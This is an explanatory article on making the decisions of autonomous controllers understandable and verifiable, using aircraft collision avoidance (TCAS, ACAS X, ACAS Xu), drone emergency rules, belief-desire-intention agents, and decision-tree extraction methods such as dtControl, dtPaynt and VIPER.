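# Explaining the Decisions of Autonomous Systems with Logical and Probabilistic Models in Safety-Critical Settings

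## Controllers, models and what an explanation has to show

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses some of its own actions, such as a drone that steers around another aircraft or a car that brakes for a pedestrian. The controller is the part that chooses, and its policy is the mapping from situations to actions. "If an obstacle is closer than two metres, stop; otherwise keep going" is a complete policy for a very simple robot. Engineers once wrote nearly all such policies by hand, but now they often compute them from a mathematical model or train them into a neural network. The result can be a black-box policy, meaning that nobody can work out from its form what it will do. An explanation of its decisions has to be clear enough for a person to follow and also true of the machine, which a clear account can easily fail to be.

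Aircraft collision avoidance is a good first example because engineers have built its decision logic as hand-written rules, as a table computed from a probabilistic model, and as neural networks that imitate the table. When one aircraft (the "ownship") meets another (the "intruder"), a computer on board the ownship has to decide, in the last minute before a possible collision, whether to tell the pilot to manoeuvre, and how. This system is the last layer of protection, after air traffic control and the pilots' own visual lookout. A traffic advisory alerts the pilot to look for the intruder, and a resolution advisory gives an instruction, such as to descend at 1,500 feet a minute.

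### TCAS: rules written by hand

Airliners today carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which the United States has required on passenger aircraft with more than 30 seats since the end of 1993. Its logic is a large set of if-then rules. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) sets out a simplified version of the core logic.

TCAS first extends both flight paths in straight lines and calculates the time until the aircraft are closest. The basic quantity is distance divided by closing speed, so an intruder 5 nautical miles away and closing at 600 knots is 30 seconds away. The pilot gets an alert if the time and the predicted miss distance both fall below their thresholds. For a resolution advisory, the time threshold is between 15 and 35 seconds, according to slides from the FAA, the US aviation regulator.

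TCAS then chooses a direction. It projects a standard climb and a standard descent, each with a five-second delay for the pilot to react, and picks the one that leaves more vertical distance at closest approach. Next it projects every advisory in that direction and issues the weakest one that still gives enough separation. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the direction is down and the required separation is 400 feet. The candidates are to limit the climb to 500 feet a minute, to stop climbing, to descend at 1,500 feet a minute, or to descend at 2,500. The two mildest leave too little separation, so TCAS tells the pilot to descend at 1,500. TCAS also applies many further rules. For instance, when a climb and a descent would both give enough separation, it chooses the one that avoids crossing the intruder's altitude, according to the FAA slides.

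Logic like this can take the form of a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. A toy tree might first test whether the closest approach is less than 25 seconds away. If it isn't, the system gives no advisory. If it is, a second test checks whether a descent would leave more room than a climb. The system advises a descent if it would and a climb if it wouldn't. Anyone can trace a decision through such a tree and see why it was made.

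The rules also work well. Katz and colleagues cite modelling in which TCAS reduces the risk of mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 when one of the two aircraft carries it, and by a factor of about 62 when both carry it and both crews comply.

### ACAS X: a policy computed from a model

The designers of the intended successor, ACAS X, described how encounters tend to unfold and what they wanted to avoid, then had a computer find the best action for every situation. They did not write rules of the form "if the intruder is above, descend".

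A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which each action leads to each next state, and a cost (or reward) for what happens. In the version of ACAS X that issues vertical advisories, a state consists of the relative altitude, the two aircraft's vertical rates, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The actions are the advisories. The model treats the intruder's acceleration and the pilot's response time as random. It assigns a high cost to a collision and much lower costs to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

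A one-decision MDP with invented numbers shows how the designers' weights determine when the system issues an alert. A collision has a penalty of 1,000 and an advisory has a penalty of 10. The probability of a collision is 0.005 if the system does nothing and 0.001 if it advises a climb. Doing nothing then has an expected penalty of 0.005 × 1,000 = 5, and the climb has an expected penalty of 10 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 11, so the best policy is to stay silent. If the probabilities rise to 0.05 and 0.01, the expected penalties become 50 and 20, and the best policy is to advise a climb. If the penalty for an advisory were only 3, advising a climb would be better even at the original probabilities, with an expected penalty of 4 instead of 5.

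Real encounters involve a decision every second or so, and each affects the next. ACAS X therefore relies on dynamic programming, which starts at the moment of possible collision and works backwards. For each state *s* and action *a* it computes

$$Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\min_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where *c* is the immediate cost, *p* is the probability of arriving in state *s′*, and the last term is the cost of behaving as well as possible from there on. The values of *Q* go into a table. In flight the system looks up its current state (or an average over several possible states, since its sensors are imperfect) and takes the action with the lowest cost.

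The resulting policy has features that few people would have written as rules. Katz and colleagues show a region where a collision is imminent and the best action is no advisory, because neither a climb nor a descent would still help. In another region, the intruder is almost level with the ownship and the best action is to wait, because it is not yet clear whether the intruder will end up above or below. Both features make sense in light of the model, but neither is visible from the numbers in the table.

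The approach seems to work. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) cites FAA simulation studies in which ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, improved safety by 20% and cut the alert rate by 65%. No ACAS Xa was in operational service when the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* came out in January 2026.

### ACAS Xu: a table too large to carry

ACAS Xu, the variant for unmanned aircraft, can also order turns, and the table for those turns has seven inputs: the distance and direction of the intruder, its relative heading, the two speeds, the time until vertical separation runs out, and the previous advisory. It has five possible outputs: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, report that the original table took up hundreds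 of gigabytes. Reducing it by a factor of 180 still left 600 million numbers and more than 2 gigabytes, while a table for older avionics should be under about 120 megabytes.

So they trained a neural network to reproduce the table's scores. It took up 2.4 megabytes and chose a different advisory from the table in 2.02% of states. They also tried decision trees of up to 100 megabytes, which got more than 6% of states wrong. The network was too slow, so they later replaced it with 45 small ones, each covering one slice of the inputs.

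In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the single network trained to copy the table had fewer near mid-air collisions (passes within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally) than the table itself, about 1.3 per 10,000 encounters against 1.5. Julian and colleagues attribute this to the network smoothing the jumps between grid points. The final set of 45 networks had about as many near-collisions as a revised table and reversed its advisories slightly more often.

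*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compares five of the 45 networks with the tables state by state. The networks matched the table in 92 to 99% of the states where it gives "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70% of those where it orders a turn. The figure for turns is well below the 90 to 94% that Julian and colleagues had reported for their single large network. The networks may have been trained on a different table from the one used in the comparison, since Julian and colleagues counted 120 million states in all, and Boniol and colleagues nearly 90 million in each of five tables. This could explain part of the difference. Even so, an overall error rate of a few per cent is little evidence that a network is accurate in the states that matter, because in most states the right answer is to do nothing.

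These networks would replace the table, so they count as controllers. A surrogate, by contrast, is a readable model built to imitate a controller that remains in use. Suppose a network continues to issue the advisories, and an engineer trains a six-branch decision tree on a record of its choices. The tree does not control the aircraft, and its usefulness depends on how well it predicts the network's choices, a property known as fidelity. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, makes a corresponding distinction between intrinsic explanation, where the policy itself has a readable form, and post-hoc explanation, which comes after training and leaves the policy unchanged.

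An MDP is a model of the environment, not a surrogate for the controller. It describes how aircraft and pilots respond, and it can be clear even when the policy computed from it, or a network trained on that policy, is opaque.

### What a readable form buys

Engineers can read every rule in TCAS but still find it hard to say what changing one would do. Katz and colleagues write that any change to the logic or its parameters can shift the collision risk and the alert rate in ways that are hard to predict, so even small changes need extensive analysis. This is because both quantities depend on how the rules interact with one another and with the traffic and pilots, which are not part of the rules.

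Before TCAS was introduced, radar data suggested that in 90% of cases an aircraft would need to move less than 300 feet vertically to resolve a conflict. The FAA's *Introduction to TCAS II Version 7.1* (2011) reports that in service aircraft often moved much farther, enough to disturb air traffic control, and a major revision of TCAS followed.

Under another rule, pilots heard "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" when they needed to reduce their rate of climb or descent. Some increased it instead. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), from the European air traffic organisation, mentions 15 such responses in French airspace in 2004 and 2005. Inspecting the logic alone would not have revealed this fault. Version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off", which sometimes requires a larger change in vertical speed than the situation needs but is hard to misunderstand.

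The rules for reversing an advisory had a more serious gap. Version 7.0 could change "climb" to "descend" if the original order stopped working, but it failed to do so when two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically. That can happen when one crew follows its advisory and the other does not. In 2002, a controller told a Tupolev over Überlingen, Germany, to descend while its TCAS called for a climb. The crew obeyed the controller, the other aircraft followed its own advisory to descend, and the collision killed 71 people. Version 7.1 added a reversal for this situation, which it allows if at least ten seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least four remain before closest approach.

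Timing conditions like these can be written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, with operators such as "always" and "eventually". The ten-second condition becomes "always, if a first advisory appears, then no reversal of this kind occurs during the next ten seconds". A program can check whether a recorded flight, or every run of a model, satisfies that sentence, but it cannot determine whether ten seconds is the right number.

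Engineers use simulation to find out how a collision avoidance system will behave. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* compared ACAS Xa with TCAS on encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours. The effects of settings were no easier to predict for ACAS X than for TCAS, and tuning took 15 months of alternating simulation and adjustment. However, the ACAS X designers could debate a short list of costs and probabilities instead of a long list of interacting rules.

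Size is the other limit. In *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2021) call a model simulatable if a person can work through it unaided, and they note that a very deep decision tree fails this test while a tiny neural network may pass it. The 100-megabyte trees that Julian and colleagues tried are too large for anyone to read. Boniol and colleagues instead propose a decision diagram, which is roughly a decision tree that stores identical branches only once. It reproduces the chosen advisories exactly and shrinks each table from 944 megabytes to between 1.8 and 2.8 megabytes. One of the five diagrams still has 483,638 nodes, and the five together take up about 1.5 million lines of program code.

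But a computer can answer questions about such a diagram exactly. For example, Boniol and colleagues checked all five tables and found that an intruder directly behind the ownship and no faster than it, within a certain range of distances, never triggers an alert. A small decision tree is useful because a machine can check it and a person can follow it, but most real controllers are not small.

### Three claims an explanation can make

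People use "because" for at least three kinds of statement about a controller, and each kind needs its own evidence. All three apply to the collision between an airliner and a US Army helicopter near Washington on 29 January 2025, which killed all 67 people aboard the two aircraft.

The airliner's TCAS gave no resolution advisory because it suppresses them below about 1,000 feet above the ground. According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, the system functioned as designed. An engineer can test such a claim by running the same encounter through the same unit.

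**Why the designers or their model count the action as right.** EUROCONTROL explains that an early revision of TCAS raised the altitude threshold for advisories to make the system fit better with air traffic control, and that the next revision aimed to reduce nuisance alerts at low altitude. These changes reflect judgements about trade-offs, which people can dispute while agreeing on how the system behaves. A bill that the NTSB reviewed after the accident would have the FAA study whether lowering the limits in ACAS Xa is feasible, which suggests how much a one-line rule can matter. In ACAS X, an action is justified by having the lowest expected cost in the MDP. If the MDP assumes that pilots respond faster than they do, the advisory may be bad even though the arithmetic is correct.

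The standard for correctness is not always obvious. Researchers had written ten properties that the ACAS Xu networks ought to satisfy and proved them for some of the networks. When Boniol and colleagues checked the same properties on the tables that the networks approximate, four of the ten failed on at least one table. Either the tables or the properties are wrong in those states, and the proofs for the networks cannot show which.

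Explaining what caused an outcome can require facts that a description of the system leaves out. The NTSB report on the Washington collision discusses the design of the helicopter routes, heavy reliance on pilots to keep apart by sight, blocked radio transmissions, the controller's workload and the limits of the alerting equipment. A complete and faithful description of TCAS would contain almost none of this.

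### Who asks, and what they ask

| Who asks | Typical question | In collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Why this action? | Why climb, when air traffic control has just told me to descend? |
| Engineer | Why not another action? | Why did the system wait when it could have alerted five seconds earlier? |
| Certifier | When will it fail? | In which encounters does the system miss a collision, or cause one? |
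| Investigator | What would have prevented this? | Would a different alerting system have changed the outcome? |

The division is loose, since an engineer will eventually ask all four questions. But the questions require explanations of different things. Saulières sorts explanation methods by whether they address a single action, a particular sequence of events or the whole policy. The operator mostly wants the first, the investigator the second and the certifier the third.

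A pilot has a few seconds and one advisory to act on, so an explanation may have to be as short as "traffic below, climbing". An engineer can get most of an answer from the table of costs, because it includes a number for the action that the system did not take. The decision diagrams discard those numbers, so they cannot show how close the second-best action was. A certifier needs statements that cover encounters nobody has flown yet. Some answers are uncomfortable, such as the finding in safety studies described by the FAA that TCAS would itself induce some near mid-air collisions. The same studies found that it would reduce the total to less than a tenth of what it would have been without the system.

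The investigator asks a counterfactual question, about what would have happened had something been different, and answering it requires a model of the world as well as of the controller. The NTSB ran a simulation of this kind for the Washington collision. It found that an alerting system using the position reports aircraft broadcast would have given the airliner's crew two alerts about the helicopter, the first 59 seconds before impact. Simulating the alerts does not show whether the crew would then have seen the helicopter and turned away in time, because that depends on how the pilots would have responded.

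## Building a controller whose decision logic can be read

If the readable model is itself the controller, there is no need to check how closely a separate model matches it. TCAS, with its hand-written rules, is an example. Engineers can also write programs that choose actions based on stated beliefs and goals, or have a computer search for a small decision tree or a short set of rules.

### A rule list for a failing drone

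Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2021), in *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV*, design a safety system for a drone that would carry defibrillators across a city. The drone weighs up to 7 kilograms, is about a metre across and flies at a height of about 120 metres, out of its operator's sight. If something fails, one of four rules determines what it does:

1. If an external service is temporarily unavailable, hover.
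2. If communication is permanently unavailable, or an on-board failure still leaves the drone able to navigate, return to base.
3. If the drone cannot navigate but can still control its trajectory, make an emergency landing.
4. If it can neither continue the flight nor land safely, stop the engines and open a parachute.

Suppose the radio link drops out halfway through a delivery, while the drone can still navigate. At first the loss may be temporary, so the drone hovers (rule 1). If the link does not come back, the drone returns to base (rule 2). "It turned back because it had permanently lost contact and could still navigate" is a complete explanation, and it is true because it states the conditions in the rule. But the rules don't specify how long the link must be down before the loss counts as permanent, so whoever writes the code has to choose a number. Without that number, nobody can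 predict whether the drone will turn back after ten seconds or two minutes.

Suppose the drone permanently loses the ability to determine its position but can still steer. It cannot find its way back to base, so it makes an emergency landing (rule 3). Its software proposes a landing zone from a camera image, and a separate monitor checks it. If the monitor rejects the zone, the software proposes another or, if a second attempt would be unsafe, ends the flight by parachute (rule 4).

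The order of the rules matches the severity of the hazards. Guerin and colleagues rate a landing on a busy road as the worst outcome, because it could cause a traffic accident with several deaths. A parachute makes the drone less dangerous to a pedestrian, but the drone can still come down among cars, so a parachute descent without a chosen landing zone makes sense as the last resort.

### Choosing by beliefs and goals

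Four rules are enough for four emergency responses, but a robot that pursues several goals while its information changes needs many more. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that organises them. A belief is a stored statement, such as "square (1,2) is empty", which may be false. A goal is a statement the program acts to make true, and an intention is a goal it is actively pursuing. Each plan has a trigger, a guard (conditions that must hold before the program can use the plan) and a list of steps.

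Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, give the program of a simulated robot that searches a collapsed building, laid out as a grid, for a trapped person. Its goal is to be able to leave. Its main plans are:

- If it has no belief that a person is in its current square, and other squares remain unchecked, it records the square as empty and moves to an unchecked one.
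- If it believes a person is there, it records the find and sends the location to a second robot, which lifts rubble.
- If it believes every square is empty, it concludes that it can leave.

Suppose a log shows that the robot is at (1,2), has detected nobody there, lists (2,0) as unchecked, and selects the first plan. The robot moved because it had found nobody at (1,2) and had not yet checked (2,0). The program tested exactly those conditions before it acted, so this explanation is not reconstructed afterwards. The log also supports a contrastive explanation of why the robot did not choose another plan, because it shows which guards were false. But the plan contains no reason for going to (2,0) rather than (0,1), since any unchecked square would have satisfied it.

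Dennis and colleagues argue that a report on an accident or near miss should be written in terms of the information the system had and its goals.

A log covers only one run. A model checker is a program that follows every possible execution of a system and tests a logical statement against each. The obstacle is that a robot's behaviour depends on its surroundings, which nobody can list in full. Dennis and colleagues avoid modelling the surroundings in detail. Whenever the robot requests sensor data, the checker explores both possibilities, that the sensor detects a person and that it does not. One of the statements they checked was

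$$\Box\,(\mathbf{B}\,\text{can leave} \Rightarrow (\mathbf{B}\,\text{found} \vee \mathbf{B}\,\text{area empty}))$$

where □ means "always" and **B** means "the robot believes". In words, whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty. The checker confirmed this for the program itself, not for a simplified model of it. It also confirmed that a robot that never detects anyone will eventually believe it has visited all nine squares of a three-by-three grid.

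These proofs cover every choice the robot can make given its beliefs, but they do not establish that the beliefs are true. The property proved is that the agent never believes something bad is happening, whereas an ordinary safety property is that nothing bad ever happens. To prove that the robot would actually find the person, Dennis and colleagues had to assume that the sensor detects a person exactly when the robot is in the same square, that the robot is always where it believes it is, and that the person stays still. Without the last assumption the proof fails, because the person could crawl into a square the robot has already checked.

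A stronger proof can come from a worse design, as with the rubble-lifting robot. One version concludes that the person is free because it has moved some rubble, and Dennis and colleagues could prove that it will eventually believe the person is free. A more careful version keeps lifting until its sensors show that the area is clear. Because its belief depends on sensor readings, they could prove only that it will form the intention to free the person.

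A model checker could confirm that a delivery drone never opens its parachute while it believes it can reach a safe landing zone, but not that the zone is a lawn rather than a road. Errors can also enter when software turns measurements into beliefs. In a satellite controller that Dennis and colleagues describe, a separate component translates readings such as "thruster fuel pressure is 65.3" into statements such as "a thruster is broken". If the threshold for "broken" is badly chosen, the agent could reason correctly from a false belief.

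### Small trees computed from an MDP

A computer can search an MDP of the task for the best policy that fits into a small decision tree, so engineers do not have to write the rules themselves. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a robot in a maze, where each move has a 10% chance of taking the robot into the wrong cell. The best possible policy takes 12.8 steps on average to reach the exit, and a tree that reproduces it needs four layers of tests. The best policy that fits into two layers takes 13.3 steps. The smaller tree directs the robot away from an awkward corner of the maze, but its moves inside that corner are poor.

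Their tool, dtPaynt, starts with the set of all trees up to a chosen depth. It then repeats the following steps:

1. It computes the best policy that uses, in each state, only actions that at least one tree in the set would choose. This policy may not fit into any single tree.
2. If even this policy is no better than the best tree so far, it discards the whole set.
3. Otherwise, a logic solver checks whether a single tree in the set can express the policy. If one can, the tool keeps that tree as the new best.
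4. If none can, the solver identifies states whose actions do not fit together in one tree. The tool uses them to split the set in two, and searches each half.

With unlimited time, this finds the best tree of the chosen depth. In the experiments, most searches ran into a 20-minute limit.

Andriushchenko and colleagues score each tree on a scale where 0 matches acting at random and 1 is the optimum. On a model of a consensus protocol, in which computers must agree on a value, a tree with 10 tests scored 0.93. It was about 38 times smaller than the tree from dtControl, a tool that converts a finished policy into a tree. On a network protocol with 1.5 million states, dtPaynt reduced dtControl's tree from 236 tests to 22 and lost less than 1% of the performance. But on one of the mazes, a tree 25 times smaller than dtControl's scored only 0.76, and a larger version of the consensus protocol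 still needed 452 tests to score 0.99.

These experiments did not include neural policies, but no controller can beat the optimum on the same MDP. Where a tree scores 0.93, a neural network could therefore score at most 0.07 higher.

A controller that loses little on average can still be much less safe. In *dtControl 2+ε*, Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026) let the user set an allowed loss, ε, and build a smaller decision tree guaranteed to stay within it. Their trees are orders of magnitude smaller than those of earlier tools. They point out that a tree that misses a single crucial case may be an incorrect controller, and the guarantee helps only if ε is small enough for the task. If the best policy avoids a collision with probability 0.9999, and ε allows this probability to fall by 0.01, the permitted tree could collide about a hundred times as often.

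### Rules learned by a neural network

Computing a tree in this way requires an MDP with known probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a controller instead learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. In *Neural DNF-MT*, Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025) train a neural network whose structure corresponds to a set of rules. Each node in the first layer combines several conditions, roughly like "and", while each node in the second layer stands for an action and acts roughly like "or".

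During training the weights can take any value, as in other networks. Afterwards, the software removes connections that make little or no difference and rounds the remaining first-layer weights to 6 (the condition must be true), 0 (it does not matter) or −6 (it must be false). Each node then translates into a rule. If the best policy always takes the same action in the same situation, the software rounds the second layer too. If the policy is partly random, the second layer keeps its weights and supplies a probability for each action.

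In one task, a robot has to walk to the end of a short corridor, but in one square its controls work in reverse. A network that received the robot's position learned "go left in square 1, otherwise go right", which is optimal. Another network received only the positions of nearby walls, so it could not tell the reversed square from the one next to it. It learned to go right with probability 0.96 when there was a wall on the left only. When there were no walls, it learned to go left with probability 0.58 and right with 0.42, where always choosing the same direction would have left the robot stuck.

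Baugh and colleagues compared these networks, and the rules they extracted from them, with ordinary neural networks. In the corridor tasks, the score is minus the number of steps. In Blackjack, it is the average result per game, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. The last column gives the size of an example rule set.

| Task | Ordinary network | Rule-shaped network | Extracted rules | Number of rules |
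|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short corridor, position known | −3.00 | −3.00 | −3.00 | 2 |
| Longer corridor, only walls visible | −14.30 | −14.21 | −15.36 | 2 |
| Corridor with three doors | −8.00 | −8.00 | −8.00 | 3, plus 4 definitions |
| Blackjack | −0.057 | −0.068 | −0.099 | 238 |

The rules did as well as the ordinary network in the short corridor and the corridor with three doors, but worse on the other two tasks. In Blackjack they won 40.8% of games, against 42.8% for the ordinary network. Baugh and colleagues attribute most of the drop in performance to the rounding, which gives equal importance to conditions that had different weights. In one three-door network, weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33 all became 6, and the resulting rules were unusable because they selected two actions at once. In six of the 32 training runs on that task, the network never learned to reach the end of the corridor.

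In the published example of a successful run, the policy makes the robot open a closed door directly ahead, turn right in its starting position, and move forward if there is a wall in the top right corner of its view. The last rule does not check whether the way is clear, and presumably works because of how this corridor is laid out. An engineer can see this problem by reading the rule, but would struggle to find it in the weights of an ordinary neural network.

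Engineers can also edit the rules. Baugh and colleagues changed the task so that the robot had to operate the goal square instead of entering it. The ordinary network failed at the new task, but after the researchers edited a few rules by hand, the rule-based controller completed it in the fewest possible steps, with no further training.

### Rudin's argument and the replies to it

Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for such controllers in her 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argued that a separate explanation of a black box cannot match it in every case, because an explanation that did could replace the black box. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and its users may not know which.

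Rudin also argued that readable models need not be less accurate, at least when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or number of past offences. One of her examples is a list of three rules that predicted re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use. She reasoned that when many models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

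Her examples are mostly single predictions, whereas a controller makes a long series of decisions, each affecting the next. But the MDP experiments support her reasoning about simple models. Andriushchenko and colleagues report a case where the optimal policy from Storm, a standard MDP solver, does not fit into a five-layer tree, while another optimal policy fits into two layers. In a model with a million states, dtControl needed 393,000 tests to represent an optimal policy. dtPaynt found an equally good policy that needs no tests. This policy tries the same action in every state and acts at random where that action is unavailable.

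One reply to Rudin is that readable controllers perform worse. *Three Pathways to Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Interpretable Model and Policy Networks* (Graf and Emami, 2024) tested this on the cooling of a simulated house, where electricity cost ten times as much between noon and 6 pm. Graf and Emami wrote a rule with three branches: if power is expensive now, set the thermostat to 30°C, which effectively turns the cooling off; if it will soon be expensive, cool the house to 15°C; otherwise, aim for 20°C. The rule used two inputs and did better overall than a deep neural network that used 26, but it did badly in cool months, when it cooled the house unnecessarily. Graf and Emami think the rule did better overall because the task was simple, and they doubt that people could keep adding rules by hand for harder tasks.

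They also trained "soft" decision trees, in which each test applies a gradual cut-off to a weighted sum of inputs. A more gradual cut-off makes a tree easier to train but harder to read. These trees, too, did worse overall than the three-branch rule.

In other tasks, readable controllers perform worse. The Blackjack rules lost more than the ordinary network did. For ACAS Xu, the decision trees that Julian and colleagues tried were less accurate than their neural network, even when the trees were about forty times its size. Rudin's claim that readable models need not be less accurate is therefore a reason to try a readable controller first, but engineers have to measure any loss in performance for each task.

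**Raw sensor data.** Rules need conditions such as "there is no road below", but a camera supplies only pixels. Guerin and colleagues use a neural network to label each pixel of the drone's camera image, so the choice of landing zone can't be read the way rule 3 can. The network clearly failed to recognise roads in a picture taken at sunset and from a different height than the training images. The monitor reruns the network several times with random parts switched off, and rejects areas where the score for "road" is too high or varies too much. It caught much of the road that the network had missed, but Guerin and colleagues report that it still overlooked many areas containing roads.

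Baugh and colleagues trained a network to produce its own conditions for the three-door task, but its input was a grid of nine cells already coded as "wall", "door" and so on, which is much simpler than a camera image. On this evidence the objection holds, since a readable controller that depends on a camera still has an unreadable part. If that part produces a false condition, the controller can take a dangerous action even if every rule is sensible.

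Rules can be written in a readable form and still be too long or too numerous to follow. Few people could keep all 238 Blackjack rules in mind. Baugh and colleagues could not train their network directly on a task in which a taxi collects and delivers a passenger, so they trained it to imitate an ordinary network. Some of the resulting conditions list more than a hundred numbered states, each representing a combination of taxi position, passenger location and destination.

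Giving the tree better conditions to test can sometimes solve this. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026) describes a fruit-picking task for which the default method produced a tree with 15 layers. The researchers then added conditions by hand, such as "there are more apples left than any other fruit", and let the computer choose among different good policies. Within a minute it found a small tree that amounts to picking whichever fruit is most plentiful. Neither change would have been enough alone. The approach requires someone who already suspects which conditions matter, and nobody supplied any for the taxi task.

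Large rule sets can also be slow. Running the probabilistic rules took about two seconds per game of Blackjack, compared with about 0.0002 seconds for the ordinary network. The rounded network is much faster than the rules and chooses actions with almost the same probabilities, but it plays as badly as they do. Getting the better results of the unrounded network requires leaving that network in control. The 238 rules are then a surrogate for it, and their fidelity has to be measured.

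## Extracting a readable copy of a trained policy

When a neural network already controls a system and works well, engineers can leave it in charge and build a readable copy. Of the 34 works on such surrogates that Saulières counts, half use decision trees. The procedure usually has six steps:

1. Choose the features, meaning the quantities the copy may test, such as distance or vertical speed.
2. Collect situations, usually by running the controller in a simulator.
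3. Label each situation with the action the controller takes there.
4. Fit a readable model to the labelled situations.
5. Simplify the model.
6. Run it, and compare its actions and results with the controller's.

If the controller is a finite table, the second and third steps take no work, because the table already lists every situation with its action. The copy can then be exact. A neural policy usually has continuous inputs, so nobody can list every situation, and the copy is generally only an approximation.

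### Exact trees from finite tables

dtControl, the tool whose trees dtPaynt managed to shrink, converts tables. Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2020), in *dtControl*, describe how it works. The tool starts with all the rows of the table and considers every available test, such as "is room 2 at or below 20.625 degrees?". It picks the test that leaves the actions on each side least mixed, as measured by the entropy

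$$-\sum_u p_u \log p_u$$

where *p<sub>u</sub>* is the share of states with action *u*. The entropy is zero when all the states have the same action. The tool then repeats this on each side until every branch ends in a single action. Ordinary machine learning stops earlier, because a tree that fits every example perfectly tends to do worse on new ones. Here there are no new ones, and the finished tree keeps any guarantee that someone has proved for the table. It may not be the smallest possible tree, since finding that one is computationally hard, as *dtControl 2.0* (2021) points out.

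In one example, a controller has to keep ten rooms within a temperature range using heaters in two of them. Its table has 26,244 states, many of which permit several actions. A tree that records all the permitted actions needs 8,648 tests. Picking one action per state beforehand with a fixed rule reduces this to 2,703. dtControl picks actions while it builds the tree, favouring the permitted action that is most common in that part of the table. The resulting tree has only three tests. It turns on the first heater when room 2 is at or below 20.625 degrees, and the second when room 5 is at or below the same temperature. Ashok and colleagues point out that the building therefore needs temperature sensors in only two of the ten rooms.

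A similarly small tree for a car's cruise control showed that the car slowed down when the vehicle in front was far away. This exposed a mistake in the environment model that would have been hard to spot in a table of 295,615 states.

The three-test tree is a safe replacement for the heating table, but if the original system chose differently among the permitted actions, the tree does not correctly explain what that system did. Where a table permits only one action per state, dtControl cannot choose among actions to simplify the tree. For an aircraft model with 2.1 million states, the standard method produced an exact tree with 456,929 branches, far too many to read.

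### VIPER: copying a neural policy

The obvious way to copy a neural policy is to record it in action and fit a tree to the recording. But the tree will make small errors, and these can lead it into situations that the network never got into, where it has no examples to go by. An earlier method called DAGGER deals with this by also collecting situations from the copy's own runs. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, built on it to create VIPER, which also gives more weight to situations where a wrong action would be costly:

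1. Run the neural policy in a simulator and record the situations it gets into.
2. Label each situation with the network's action, and add it to the data.
3. Draw a training set from all the data so far, picking situations in proportion to their weight.
4. Fit a decision tree to the training set.
5. Run this tree, record the situations it gets into, and return to step 2.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that did best in testing.

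From the second round on, the tree decides where the simulated system goes, but the labels still come from the network. The weight of a situation *s* is

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

*Q(s,a)* is the expected total reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and then following the network, and *V(s)* is the expected total reward from following the network from *s* onward. These are rewards, so higher is better, unlike the costs in the ACAS X table. The weight is the difference in value between the network's choice, which should be the best action, and the worst action.

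The following example uses invented numbers for a drone. The three middle columns give *Q* for each action.

| Situation | Times recorded | Go straight | Turn left | Turn right | Weight | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 900 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Obstacle far ahead | 90 | 90 | 100 | 98 | 10 | 1/3 |
| Obstacle close ahead | 10 | 5 | 95 | 93 | 90 | 1/3 |

A tree that always goes straight would fly into every obstacle, yet it would match the network in 90% of the examples if they were unweighted. Weighting the examples reduces the match to a third, so adding a test for obstacles can improve the fit much more.

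The weight is a rough measure because it is calculated as if every error were as bad as the worst action. When an obstacle is close, turning right instead of left lowers *Q* by only 2, but VIPER still gives the situation a weight of 90. For networks that output only a probability for each action, VIPER uses the logarithms of these probabilities as *Q*. A high weight then means that the network gives some action a very low probability, but that action isn't necessarily dangerous.

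Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on the video game Pong, with the positions and movements of the ball and paddle as features. The network won every point, and so did a VIPER tree with 769 nodes (counting both tests and end points). DAGGER needed 7,967 nodes to do as well. But VIPER does not find the smallest trees, and *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) showed that other trees offer a better trade-off between size and performance.

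### What Bastani and colleagues proved

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees because software can verify them much faster than neural networks. They proved or measured four things:

- **Never losing a simplified Pong.** In this version, the ball bounces off walls and a single paddle. A 31-node tree played perfectly in 50 test games, but a logic solver found a case where it could lose. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Adding one test to the tree fixed this, as did lengthening the paddle slightly. The solver then proved that the repaired controller never loses, as long as the ball starts in the upper half of the screen and moves vertically at some minimum speed.
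- **Keeping a pole upright on a moving cart.** A tree with a single test did this as well as the network. The proof covers only the first ten time steps and uses a simplified, linear version of the physics.
- **Returning the pole to its balance point.** Neither the network nor the tree copied from it had this property. The researchers therefore copied a conventional controller instead, and proved that the new tree returns to balance from any state close enough to it, again for an approximation of the physics.
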